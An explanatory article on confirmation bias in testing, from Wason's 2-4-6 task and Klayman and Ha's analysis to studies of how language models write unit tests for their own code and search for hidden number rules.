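# Confirmation bias when AI systems write their own tests and checks

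## What did research on people find about how they test their own ideas?

Confirmation bias is a tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. A doctor who suspects one illness may ask only about its symptoms. A programmer who thinks a program works may test it only on inputs it handles well. Psychologists have studied this tendency in people since about 1960, and researchers have more recently used some of the same tasks and measures to test language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. These models often check their own work. For example, a model may write a program and then the tests for it, or answer a question and then review its answer. If it tends to choose checks that its work will pass, passing them is little evidence that the work is correct.

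The problem can appear even in a very small program, such as a leap-year function that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. The programmer tries it on 2020, 2023 and 2024, and it correctly returns yes, no and yes. Then someone tries 1900, and it wrongly returns yes. In the Gregorian calendar, a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so 1900 was not a leap year, though 2000 was.

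Programmers would call each of these trials a unit test, a short program that runs one piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. The source of the expected result is called the test oracle. For leap years, it could be a printed calendar, a trusted piece of older software or the author's own beliefs. A specification is a statement of what the code should do, regardless of how the code is written. Here the specification is the Gregorian rule, including its clause about centuries.

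The author's tests can mislead in more than one way. The author may have picked years that seemed sure to pass and never thought of 1900. Or the author may have thought of 1900 but worked out the expected answer from the same faulty rule, so that the function and its test share the mistake. Or the author, paid for each passed test, may have knowingly written tests that could not fail. These faults need different remedies, and psychological research on hypothesis testing is almost entirely about how people choose what to try.

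### Wason's 2-4-6 task

In the classic experiment, reported in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960), Peter Wason, a psychologist at University College London, gave 29 psychology students the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them that these followed a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, the students wrote down more sets of three numbers, or triples, with their reason for choosing each one. After each triple, Wason told them whether it followed the rule. They kept their record sheet in front of them, so they didn't have to rely on memory. They were to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. If the rule they announced was wrong, Wason told them so, and they continued until they found the right one, gave up or ran past 45 minutes.

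The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude". Wason deliberately made it broader than the rules that 2, 4, 6 suggests, such as "numbers going up by two". Every triple that fits this narrower rule also fits Wason's, so a student who believes in "going up by two" can try 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24, then 99, 101, 103, and hear yes every time.

Each of those triples is a positive test, a case that should fit the rule if the hypothesis is right. A negative test is a case that should not fit. For "going up by two", the triple 2, 4, 7 is a negative test, and it gets a yes, which disproves the hypothesis. Not every negative test does this. The triple 6, 4, 2 is also a negative test, but it gets a no, as someone who believed the hypothesis would expect, so it gives them no evidence against it.

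Six of the 29 students announced the right rule on their first attempt, and one never announced a rule. The other 22 first announced a wrong rule, most often "increasing intervals of two", and ten of them were right on their second attempt. By the end, 21 of the 29 had found the rule, according to *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which adapted the task for language models and found a similar confirmation bias in them.

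The six students whose first announcement was right used a larger share of negative tests, meaning triples that did not fit their current hypothesis. Wason measured this with the incompatible-to-compatible ratio, the number of negative tests divided by the number of positive tests. The mean was 1.79 for these six, or about nine negative tests for every five positive ones, and 0.24 for the 22 students whose first announcement was wrong, or about one for every four. Fifteen of the 22 proposed no incompatible triple before they announced. The 22 also announced sooner, after 3.68 triples on average, compared with 8 for the six.

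The ratio is a crude measure. Wason compared each written reason with the triple it came with and with every later triple. A student who drifted from one idea to another would therefore collect incompatible triples without trying to refute anything, and a student who wrote down more triples had more chances to do so. The ratio is probably best read as a measure of how widely a student explored. With only six people in one group, it also cannot show that exploring widely caused the success. Among students whose first announcement was wrong, those whose second was right had a mean ratio of 0.50 leading up to it, compared with 0.19 for those who were wrong again. This difference fits the same pattern but just missed statistical significance.

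Two students' records show how differently they tested their ideas. A 25-year-old in her third year tried 8, 10, 12 as "even numbers increasing in two's", then 2, 6, 10, which breaks that description. She next tried 6, 4, 2, which did not fit the rule, followed by 2, 6, 8, then 8, 54, 98, and then 1, 17, 23, which are not even numbers. After nine minutes she announced "ascending numbers". A 19-year-old in her first year tried 1, 3, 5, then 16, 18, 20, then 99, 101, 103, and announced a progression of adding two. When Wason told her this was wrong, she tried 1, 5, 9 and announced that the middle number is the mean of the outer ones. Wason rejected that too. She tried three more triples, giving "to test this theory" as her reason for two of them, but all three fitted the rule he had just rejected. She then announced the same rule in different words, and gave up at 45 minutes.

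She was one of three students who announced the same rule again in different words. Wason compared this to magic, where a believer can always blame a failed spell on how someone pronounced it. In over half the cases where he rejected a student's rule, the student's next triple still fitted that rule.

Wason anticipated some objections. Students might have announced a rule just to get out of the room, though their evident surprise at being wrong makes this unlikely. They might also have taken the task for a familiar number puzzle with one right continuation, and "increasing numbers" may have seemed too trivial to be the answer. Wason replied that failing to find the rule mattered less than using a strategy that tended to prevent students from finding it. He conceded that expecting a single answer could explain why some students announced one wrong rule before finding the right one. It explains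 the nine who announced two or more wrong rules much less well, since they had already learned that more than one rule could fit.

In Wason's other famous task, people see four cards, each with a letter on the front and a number on the back. The cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and people must choose which to turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel on its front has an even number on its back. Only a vowel with an odd number would break the rule, so the answer is E and 7. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, report that people most often choose E and 4, or E alone. Turning over the 4 is useless, because the rule allows any letter on its front. People do far better when the rule is about something concrete. Wason and Shapiro (1971), in *Natural and contrived experience in a reasoning problem*, found that 10 of 16 students solved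 a version with everyday content, against 2 of 16 for an abstract version, while prior practice with the problem's logical structure mostly did not help. In another version, the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and people are much more likely to pick out the beer drinkers and the under-19s. People seem able to look for a violation when they already know what one would look like.

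### Which tests can expose which errors

Many researchers took results like these as proof of a general and harmful confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha, at the University of Chicago, thought that this label conflated two strategies. "Seeking disconfirmation" can mean trying cases where one expects the answer no, or trying the cases most likely to prove one's hypothesis wrong. Wason designed the 2-4-6 task so that the two are equivalent, but in other tasks they can conflict.

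A hypothesis can be treated as the set of cases it covers, and the truth as the set of cases it should cover. If the two sets differ, the hypothesis covers something it should not, leaves out something it should cover, or both. A positive test checks a case inside the hypothesised set and can find only cases wrongly included, while a negative test checks a case outside it and can find only cases wrongly left out. Whether either test can find an error therefore depends on how the two sets overlap. There are five possibilities, shown here for someone whose guess is "going up by two".

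| How the guess lies to the truth | A true rule of this kind | Can a positive test expose the error? | Can a negative test expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow: the guess lies inside the truth | Any increasing numbers | No, every one gets a yes | Yes: 2, 4, 7 gets a yes |
| Partial overlap | Three even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 gets a no | Yes: 4, 6, 2 gets a yes |
| Too broad: the guess surrounds the truth | Consecutive even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 gets a no | No, every one gets a no |
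| No overlap | Decreasing numbers (impossible here, since 2, 4, 6 fits) | Yes, every one gets a no | Yes: 6, 4, 1 gets a yes |
| Exact match | Numbers going up by two | There is no error | There is no error |

Wason's students were nearly all in the first row, where only a negative test can expose the error. The leap-year function belongs in the third row. Every year that does not divide by 4 is an ordinary year, so the programmer could run the function on 2021, 2022, 2023 and every other such year without a failure. The year 1900 exposes the fault, and it is a positive test because the function counts it as a leap year. Someone who had learned from Wason's experiment always to try cases outside the hypothesis would have missed the bug.

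A small change to the code reverses this. Suppose the author learns about the error with 1900 and changes the function to reject every century year. The rule is now too narrow because it leaves out 2000, and only a negative test, such as checking that year, can find this new fault.

So neither positive nor negative tests are better in themselves. Even a test of the kind that can expose the error may miss it, as the positive tests of 2020 and 2024 did. In each 400-year cycle of the calendar, the original function counts 100 years as leap years and is wrong about three of them, so a positive test picked at random has a 3 per cent chance of exposing the error.

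The trouble is that people rarely know which row of the table they are in. Klayman and Ha offer two ways to choose all the same. One is to ask which mistake would hurt more. An employer who dreads hiring incompetent people should look hard at the applicants who seem competent, which is positive testing. With a dangerous infectious disease the worse mistake is to miss a case, so doctors should look again at people who seem healthy, and that is negative testing. Sometimes one kind of test also costs more. A university that wanted to run negative tests on its admission criteria would have to admit students it expected to fail. (A programmer has no such excuse, since trying 1900 costs no more than trying 2020.)

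The other way is to estimate how common things are. Write p(t) for the share of all cases that truly have the property in question and p(h) for the share that the hypothesis covers. Let z⁺ be the chance that a positive test exposes an error, meaning that a covered case turns out to lack the property. Let z⁻ be the chance that a negative test does so, meaning that an uncovered case turns out to have it. The cases that truly have the property are those the hypothesis gets right plus those it misses:

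p(t) = p(h)(1 − z⁺) + (1 − p(h))z⁻

Suppose now that the hypothesis is about the right size, so that p(h) equals p(t). The equation then reduces to

z⁺ = z⁻ × (1 − p(t)) / p(t)

Whenever fewer than half of all cases have the property, the fraction on the right is greater than 1, and positive tests are more likely than negative ones to expose an error. The difference can be large. Suppose 100 people out of 10,000 have an illness, and a hypothesis about risk factors picks out 100 people, 50 of them correctly. Examining one of the people picked out has a one in two chance of revealing a mistake, while examining one of the other 9,900 has a chance of 50 in 9,900, or about one in 200.

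Klayman and Ha argue that most of what people try to predict in real life is rare in this way. Their examples include schizophrenia, which affects under 1 per cent of people, and stars with planets, which astronomers at the time thought were a minority. They also considered unreliable feedback, where one contrary result is not enough to reject a hypothesis. They found that the comparison comes out much the same after subtracting the errors that even the best possible hypothesis would make.

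The most important assumption is that the guess and the true rule cover about the same number of cases, and it fails badly in the 2-4-6 task. Roughly one in six random triples fits the true rule, increasing order, while "going up by two" covers a tiny fraction of them. A student with that guess who picked random triples that didn't fit it would expose the error about one time in six, while positive tests, which use triples that do fit, would never expose it. The experiment showed people using a poor method for this problem, but the problem is unusual, and the same habit could work well elsewhere.

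This still leaves room for a real bias. In a series of experiments by Mark Snyder, William Swann and others, people who had to find out whether somebody was an extrovert tended to choose questions like "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?" An introvert can answer that about as readily as an extrovert, so the questioner learns almost nothing from the answer. Klayman and Ha blame the uninformative question rather than the positive test. "Are you shy?" is also a positive test, of the hypothesis that somebody is an introvert, but the answer can easily be no. In later studies, where people had better questions to choose from, they tended to pick informative ones, though they still preferred questions to which a yes would support their hypothesis.

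How people test their ideas also depends on the circumstances. Klayman and Ha describe positive testing as a default that people fall back on when they lack concrete knowledge of the task or have too much to keep in mind. People test more widely when they have plenty of tries and aren't rushed, and certain changes to the instructions also help. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989) separated discovering a rule from evaluating one, and found that students did try to disprove a rule when they only had to evaluate it.

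### The case for positive testing

Klayman and Ha considered a person who has one hypothesis and wants to know whether it is right. Often, though, the aim is to find the true rule among many, including rules the person has not thought of yet. Navarro and Perfors (2011) took up that problem in *Hypothesis Generation, Sparse Categories, and the Positive Test Strategy*. They began with the game of twenty questions, where the best question splits the remaining possibilities in half. In Wason's task, a player may ask only whether a particular case fits the rule, so the best case to try is one that half of the remaining rules would accept.

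If N rules are still possible and equally likely, and n₁ of them accept a case while n₂ reject it, the average uncertainty left after the player tests that case is (n₁ log₂ n₁ + n₂ log₂ n₂)/N. This is smallest when n₁ and n₂ are equal. With 32 rules, the player starts with 5 bits of uncertainty, where one bit is the amount a yes-or-no question removes when both answers are equally likely. Testing a case that 16 of the rules accept leaves 4 bits whatever the answer, while testing a case that only one rule accepts leaves about 4.8 bits on average.

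A player who could keep all 32 rules in mind would look for a case that splits them evenly and would have no reason to favour positive tests. Real players keep only one or two in mind. Suppose also that most of the possible rules are sparse, meaning that each accepts fewer than half of all possible cases. Most rules will then reject a case picked at random, so the answer will usually be no, which rules out few of them. Picking a case that fits the player's own guess adds at least one rule to those that accept it and brings the split closer to even. This also helps the player with rules nobody has thought of yet, because the answer counts against those as well.

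Navarro and Perfors argue that people's hypotheses tend to be sparse, meaning that each fits only a small share of the possible cases, because people prefer categories whose members resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. Logic alone doesn't require sparsity, since every small category, such as dogs, has a huge counterpart made up of everything else. But a small category's score is an average over only a few pairs of things, so it varies more than a large category's score. The most tightly knit categories therefore tend to be small, as do the least tightly knit. For example, the numbers 2, 4 and 6 belong together, while the remaining digits from 0 to 9 make a rather poor group. Navarro and Perfors checked this against people's ratings of how similar various numbers, family relations and countries are, and in all three domains the best categories were sparse.

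Austerweil and Griffiths prove a stronger result for a narrower situation in *Seeking confirmation is rational for deterministic hypotheses* (2011). They consider sequences in which each hypothesis predicts exactly one next event. Testing the predicted event is then the optimal choice, whether one wants the most information on average or the best chance of falsifying the current hypothesis. To illustrate falsification, if a person gives a 40 per cent chance to the hypothesis that the next number is 8, and no rival hypothesis predicts 8, asking "Is it 8?" has a 60 per cent chance of disproving the hypothesis. Asking "Is it 9?" disproves it only if the answer is yes, and 9 shares that 60 per cent with every other number. The proof assumes that people predict the next event according to the rules of probability and test the hypothesis they believe most. Four experiments supported both assumptions.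 The proof does not apply to Wason's students or the leap-year function, because "going up by two" and "divisible by 4" each cover many cases.

The argument from sparse rules applies more widely, and it makes the students' first few triples look reasonable. It does much less to justify announcing a rule with high confidence after three or four tries. Navarro and Perfors point out that the advantage of positive tests shrinks as alternatives are ruled out, and they cite earlier experiments in which people did better if they began by confirming and then moved on to disconfirming. The students' error was to treat a run of yeses as sufficient when none of their triples could have distinguished "going up by two" from "going up".

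### People who test software

All these tasks are puzzles, which leaves open whether people whose job is to find faults have the same habit. In *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues (1994) noted that most demonstrations of positive testing had used rather abstract problems. In two experiments, they watched people with varying levels of expertise do functional testing, which means running a program and comparing what it does with what it should do. They found substantial evidence that the testers favoured cases that would confirm that the program worked.

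Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994), in *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, asked testers to talk aloud as they worked so the researchers could hear the hypotheses behind the tests. The testers again chose their tests in a biased way, and their hypotheses seemed to come from the program's specification. The researchers concluded that the bias could seriously damage the quality of testing and called for complete and thorough specifications.

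The leap-year function shows why a complete specification would help. A tester who is told only that "a leap year is a year that divides by 4" will probably try a few years that do and a few that do not. Given the full Gregorian rule, the same tester will very likely try 1900 and 2000 without any change in habits, because the rule includes a clause about centuries. However, a tester who follows the specification closely is also likely to miss whatever its writer forgot.

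Unlike Klayman and Ha, Teasley and colleagues define positive testing by its purpose, as the use of cases meant to support the hypothesis. In Klayman and Ha's sense, 1900 is a positive test of the leap-year rule, yet anyone who tries 1900 is almost certainly hoping to break the function. The software studies are therefore evidence that testers favour cases they expect to pass, but not that testers need more inputs for which the correct answer is no.

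Based on Klayman and Ha's argument about rare things, a tester might be able to use the habit of positive testing to find bugs. Failures are rare in a mostly sound program, so the useful hypothesis to test positively is about where the program fails. Someone who asks which years the function probably gets wrong will think of the century years fairly soon, and each century year they try is then a positive test of that suspicion.

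Programmers who write unit tests also usually have to supply the expected result as well as the input. Wason's students did not, because in the 2-4-6 task the experimenter answered every test, always correctly. Wason wrote that "in real life there is no authority to pronounce judgement on inferences". If the author of the leap-year function picks 1900, an excellent year to test, but writes down "leap year" as the expected answer, the test passes and the fault remains.

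## How can one tell whether a check could have exposed an error?

The most reliable way to tell is to run the check both on work that contains the error and on work that does not. For a unit test, that means the faulty code and a corrected version. There are four possible results, shown here for tests of the leap-year function. The faulty version treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year, and the corrected version follows the full Gregorian rule.

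| What the test expects | Faulty function | Corrected function | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 is not a leap year | Fails | Passes | Fault-revealing |
| 1900 is a leap year | Passes | Fails | Fault-enforcing |
| 2024 is a leap year | Passes | Passes | Uninformative |
| 2000 is not a leap year | Fails | Fails | Invalid |

Only the fault-revealing test exposes the mistake about 1900. The fault-enforcing test contains the same mistake as the function, so it fails once somebody corrects the function, and the programmer then has to work out whether the code or the test is wrong. The invalid test might come from someone who only partly remembers the exception for century years. It fails on the faulty function, but for a year that the function handles correctly, so it still fails after the repair. The uninformative test can't reveal this fault, but it would expose a function that returned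 "no" for every year.

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) distinguish fault-revealing tests from fault-enforcing ones, and call uninformative tests weak. Other researchers call fault-revealing tests "effective" and fault-enforcing tests "misguided".

### Why passing on faulty code is not enough to show bias

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, showed language models a faulty program, asked for tests, and counted how many passed on that program. On average 34.8 per cent did, and the researchers treated these tests as repeating the program's mistakes.

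Even a careful tester would do badly by this count. Suppose someone picks years at random and takes the expected results from a printed calendar rather than from the code. Those results are all correct, but the faulty leap-year function gives the right answer for 397 years in every 400, so over 99 per cent of the tests will pass on it.

Huang and colleagues' own comparison supports this. When the models saw a correct program instead, 26.3 per cent of their tests passed on the faulty one, so seeing the faulty code can account for only the difference of 8.5 percentage points. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) measured the overcount directly in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*. They had models write tests for 318 faulty methods from real Java projects, then ran each test on the faulty method and on the developers' repaired version. About 94 per cent of the tests that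 passed on the faulty code also passed on the repaired code, so only about 6 per cent were fault-enforcing.

That 94 per cent does not rule out confirmation bias. An author who copies expected results from faulty code produces fault-enforcing tests, which have their own category in the four-way table. But an author who chooses inputs that seem sure to pass produces uninformative tests, and so does a careful author with bad luck. Telling these last two apart requires comparing the number of fault-revealing tests with the number that a neutral way of choosing inputs would have produced.

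### How far a pass should raise belief

Outside an experiment, there is usually no corrected version to compare with. The programmer has one program and a set of tests, or test suite, that it passes, and must decide how far to trust it. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer:

P(correct | pass) = P(pass | correct)P(correct) / [P(pass | correct)P(correct) + P(pass | wrong)P(wrong)]

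The vertical bar means "given". P(correct) is the programmer's belief that the code is right before running the tests, and P(wrong) is 1 minus P(correct). P(pass | correct) is the chance that correct code passes the whole suite, and P(pass | wrong) is the chance that wrong code does.

Suppose the programmer starts with a belief of 0.6, and correct code passes 95 per cent of the time. If the suite catches 25 per cent of faults, wrong code passes 75 per cent of the time, and the calculation is

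0.95 × 0.6 / (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4) = 0.57 / 0.87 ≈ 0.66

A suite that catches 14 per cent of faults raises belief to about 0.62, and one that catches every fault raises it to 1. A suite would have to catch 92.5 per cent of faults to raise belief to 0.95.

The 0.6 and the 0.95 are assumptions made for the example. The other two figures are average detection rates from *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026): 25 per cent for tests that models wrote from the task description alone, and 14 per cent for tests they wrote after producing faulty code. The study left out the faults that were easiest to find, so tests would probably catch a larger share of ordinary mistakes. The example also assumes that wrong code always passes a suite that misses its fault, though in practice such code would sometimes fail an invalid test.

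The assumption that correct code nearly always passes is too optimistic, at least for older models. When the models in Huang and colleagues' study wrote tests from the task description alone, every test passed on the correct code for between 36 and 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the set of problems. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, which measures how often correct code fails. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) reports both rates together for this reason, and warns against treating a passing test suite as proof that the code is correct.

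Passing a test can even be evidence that the code is wrong. If the suite includes the test "1900 is a leap year", any function that passes it must be wrong, because 1900 was not a leap year. Silva and Perera (2026), in *BACE*, allow for this in a system that writes programs and tests together and updates the probability that each is correct. Their version of the formula has separate probabilities for wrong code passing a valid test and wrong code passing a broken one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wrong code passes three quarters of valid tests and half of broken ones, while correct code passes a tenth of broken ones. Then a pass raises the probability that the code is correct only if the test has at least a 62 per cent chance of being valid. Below that, wrong code is more likely to pass than correct code, so a pass lowers the probability.

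### Severe tests

A check is disconfirming if it has a real chance of failing when the work is wrong, meaning that P(pass | wrong) is well below 1. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of science at Virginia Tech, bases her account of scientific evidence on a similar requirement. In *Severe Testing* (2025), she holds that data support a claim only if the claim agrees with the data and would, with high probability, not have passed the test so well if it were false.

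Mayo's earlier book, *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), has a name for a method that is practically guaranteed to find agreement: "bad evidence, no test". Some test-writing tools come close to this. As Charoosaei and colleagues explain, they keep a test only if it passes on the current code, and rewrite or discard the rest. If the code is faulty, every test that survives must be uninformative or fault-enforcing. The final suite will pass whether the code is right or wrong, so both chances in the formula are 1, and a belief of 0.6 stays at 0.6. (Such a suite can still be useful for noticing when a later change alters what the code does.)

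Severity differs from the degree of belief that the formula produces. A programmer who is 99 per cent sure that some code works, and then sees it pass a suite that catches 14 per cent of faults, will still be about 99 per cent sure. The claim that the code works is then probable but, in Mayo's terms, poorly tested, because almost none of the confidence comes from the tests. Mayo also objects to measures of evidence that use only the results in hand and leave out how somebody selected them. Anyone who applies the formula to the ten tests that an author kept, without asking how many the author threw away, makes that mistake. P(pass | wrong) has to cover the whole procedure, including the deletions.

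### When the code and the tests share a mistake

More tests should make it harder for wrong code to pass. If each test has a one in four chance of exposing a fault, and the tests miss faults independently, wrong code passes ten of them with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.06. If the starting belief that the code is correct is again 0.6, passing all ten raises it to 0.96.

Now suppose that half of all wrong programs are wrong because the author misunderstood the task, and that the same author writes the tests from the same misunderstanding. No test will expose those faults, however many there are. The other half are slips that each test exposes one time in four, as before. For n tests,

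P(pass | wrong) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75ⁿ

| Number of tests | Wrong code passes, no shared mistakes | Belief after a pass | Wrong code passes, half of mistakes shared | Belief after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 100 | Almost 0 | Almost 1 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

With shared mistakes, the last 90 tests raise belief that the code is correct by about one percentage point. The share of wrong programs with shared mistakes limits how high belief can rise, however many tests of the same kind are added. Even if only one wrong program in ten has a shared mistake, belief cannot rise above 0.93. All these figures are invented, and they make large suites look better than they are, because they keep the chance that correct code passes at 0.95. In practice, each extra test may have a wrong expected result and fail correct code.

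An author who thinks every fourth year is a leap year can write a leap-year function and a test for each year from 1600 to 2400. All 801 tests will pass, including the wrong ones for 1700, 1800, 1900, 2100, 2200 and 2300.

Since the 1980s, engineers have studied how often separately written programs fail on the same inputs because of N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the system takes a majority vote. The method works best if the versions fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers each write a missile-launch program from the same specification, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

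In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI coding agents wrote using different models and three programming languages. They ran every program on the same million random inputs. If the programs had failed independently, at their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but this happened on 429. The researchers traced many of these joint failures to parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous.

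Someone who writes a test's expected result is in effect answering the same question as the program. If they read an ambiguous sentence the way the programmer did, they will tend to approve the resulting mistake, even without seeing the code. But the programs in this experiment shared only some of their failures. Groups of three programs that decided by majority vote failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for a single program, so voting removed about two thirds of the failures.

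### What the usual measures of a test suite can miss

Since programmers rarely know P(pass | wrong), they judge their tests by measures that are easier to obtain. The most common is line coverage, the share of the code's lines that run during the tests. It reveals code that no test has run. However, the faulty leap-year function can be a single line, so testing any one year gives it full coverage. The fault is a missing clause about centuries, and line coverage measures only code that has been written. Branch coverage is stricter, requiring the tests to produce every outcome of every decision in the code, but testing 2023 and 2024 meets that requirement without exposing the fault.

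Coverage also doesn't measure whether the expected results are right. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) points out that a coverage tool may record the lines that ran before a test failed, so a test with a wrong expected result can add as much coverage as a correct one. In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, the tests written from the task description and those written after faulty code both covered between 95 and 99 per cent of lines for every model, even though they differed in how many faults they caught.

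The mutation score is a stricter measure. A tool makes copies of the program, plants one small fault in each, and reruns the tests. The score is the share of these copies, called mutants, for which at least one test gives a different result. Suppose the tests of the leap-year function use 2020, 2023 and 2024, and the tool changes "divisible by 4" to "divisible by 2". All three answers stay the same, so the tests miss the fault. The programmer can then see that no test uses an even year that is not divisible by 4. Adding a test for 2022 would detect the fault.

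Mutation testing plants small faults in a program and measures how many the tests detect. It does not reveal that a leap-year function that checks only for divisibility by 4 wrongly accepts 1900, because the tool compares its mutants with the existing program, which already contains that error. A test that wrongly asserts "1900 is a leap year" can even improve the score. If the tool changes the 4 to an 8, the function rejects 1900, the test fails, and the suite gets credit for detecting the planted fault.

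The score can also underrate the tests. If the tool changes "the remainder is 0" to "the remainder is 0 or less", the function behaves exactly as before, because the remainder is never negative. No test can detect such a change, called an equivalent mutant, and no general method can identify every mutant of this kind. To exclude them, Charoosaei and colleagues gave a language model up to eight attempts per surviving mutant to write a test that could tell it from the original, and dropped the mutant if every attempt failed. This probably also removed some real faults that were hard to detect.

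Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, examined how useful these measures are when models write both the code and the tests. They collected 6,066 faulty programs. For each measure, they picked tests at random from a large pool and kept those that raised the score, until the selected tests scored as high as the whole pool. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from the correct one, and detects the fault if its expected result also shows that the faulty output is wrong. On average, the selected suites triggered between 32 and 39 per cent of the faults but detected only 1 or 2 per cent, and the choice of measure made little difference.

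These faults were deliberately hard, so the low rates are weak evidence about ordinary ones. The gap between triggering and detecting a fault is more informative. The tests often used an input that could reveal the fault, the equivalent of 1900, but gave the wrong answer as the expected result.

The fail-then-pass criterion does take account of the expected result. It accepts a test only if the test fails before a repair and passes after it, which is the definition of a fault-revealing test. This excludes fault-enforcing, uninformative and invalid tests, but only if the repair is correct. Zhao and colleagues, for example, treat the developers' repaired version as the standard of correct behaviour. Suppose a programmer repairs the leap-year function by making it reject every century year. The incorrect test "2000 is not a leap year" fails before this repair and passes after it, so the criterion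 accepts it. The correct test, "2000 is a leap year", passes before and fails after, so it looks fault-enforcing.

A test can also fail before a repair for a trivial reason, such as calling a function that the repair introduces. The criterion applies only to faults that somebody has already found and repaired. It is therefore a good way to grade tests afterwards, but it doesn't help an author whose tests all pass and who has not yet thought of testing 1900.

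## Do language models choose confirming tests when they look for a rule?

Wason's 2-4-6 task isolates how a player chooses tests and learns from the results, because the experimenter supplies every answer. Jhaveri and colleagues adapted it for language models in April 2026 and found that the models mostly tried numbers that fitted their current guess at the rule. A later study that used words instead of numbers found that some newer models choose confirming tests much less often.

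### The number game

Each game starts with three whole numbers that fit a hidden rule. The model states a guess at the rule and then proposes another triple, and a program reports whether that triple fits. Guesses and tests alternate for 45 turns. The model gets no feedback on its guesses and succeeds if any of them matches the rule.

The researchers replaced Wason's single rule with sets of four overlapping rules. One set consists of "all prime numbers", "non-increasing", "all positive" and "contains a prime". The triple 89, 67, 2 fits all four, so the model can't work out from it which one is the hidden rule. For testing, the researchers used four such sets with five starting triples each. They ran each triple once with each of the set's four rules as the hidden one, which made 80 games.

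Two examples in the paper start from 12, −36, −36, and the hidden rule is that all the numbers are even. In one, the model guesses that the second and third numbers are equal. It tries 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, and repeats its guess after learning that each triple fits the hidden rule. In the other, which uses a modified prompt, the model starts with the same guess but tries 2, 4, 6. This triple also fits the hidden rule, which disproves the guess because 4 and 6 are not equal. The model changes its guess to "all three numbers are even" and then tries 2, 4, 5, which does not fit.

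Positive testing alone doesn't explain the failure in the first example. The guess only partly overlaps the hidden rule, so a positive test could have exposed the mistake. For example, the triple 3, 5, 5 fits the guess but breaks the rule. However, both triples the model tried consisted of even numbers, so they shared the property it had overlooked.

Jhaveri and colleagues tested eight models in eleven configurations. They ran three of the models, from the Qwen3 family, both with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. To calculate the incompatible-to-compatible ratio, they had another language model turn each guess into a short program that checked whether the next triple fitted the guess.

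| Model | Thinking | Games solved, of 80 | Solved by the first guess, before any test | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 5 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 17 | 7 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 18 | 14 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 27 | 10 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 26 | 18 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 33 | 12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | No | 9 | 9 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 17 | 4 | 0.37 |
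| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Yes | 28 | 6 | 0.32 |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 40 | 9 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 58 | 7 | 0.66 |

Success rates ranged from 6 to 73 per cent. The ratio of negative to positive tests was below 1 in every configuration, so each proposed more triples that fitted its guess than triples that did not. The lowest ratio was 0.14, or about one negative test for every seven positive ones.

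However, the ratio that random picks would produce depends on the guess, so a ratio of 1 is not a neutral point. If a player guesses "all prime numbers" and picks triples at random from the numbers −99 to 100, only about one triple in 512 will fit the guess, so the ratio will be about 511. If the guess is "at least one odd number", seven random triples in eight will fit, and the ratio will be about 0.14. The paper's examples of wrong guesses are mostly narrow, such as "the three numbers form an arithmetic sequence". For guesses like these, a ratio below 1 means that the models picked fitting triples far more often than they would have by chance.

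### Thinking helped, but not through negative tests

Turning on thinking raised the success rates of all three Qwen3 models and lowered their ratios. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33 to 41 per cent, and its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The number of games it solved through testing rose proportionally more than its success rate, from eight to 21. Without thinking, it solved the other 18 of its 26 successful games before running any test. GPT-4o, which ran without thinking, solved nine games with its first guess and none of the other 71, so it never found a rule through testing.

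The gain from thinking therefore did not come from testing more triples that didn't fit the current guess. The ratio may have fallen because some of the earlier negative tests were accidents, since the measure counts any triple that doesn't fit the stated guess, whatever the reason for proposing it. Without thinking, the Qwen3 models wrote about seven or eight tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn, which left no room to work out whether a triple fitted.

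An earlier benchmark, *WILT* (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), separated choosing tests from drawing conclusions. Models had to find 50 hidden rules about three numbers, with up to 30 tests and one final guess for each rule. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 14 (28 per cent). The researchers named confirming tests as a common failure but did not measure how often models chose them. Some models also repeated tests, which could give them no new information. DeepSeek-v2.5-chat used about 27 tests per rule, and about ten of those were repeats.

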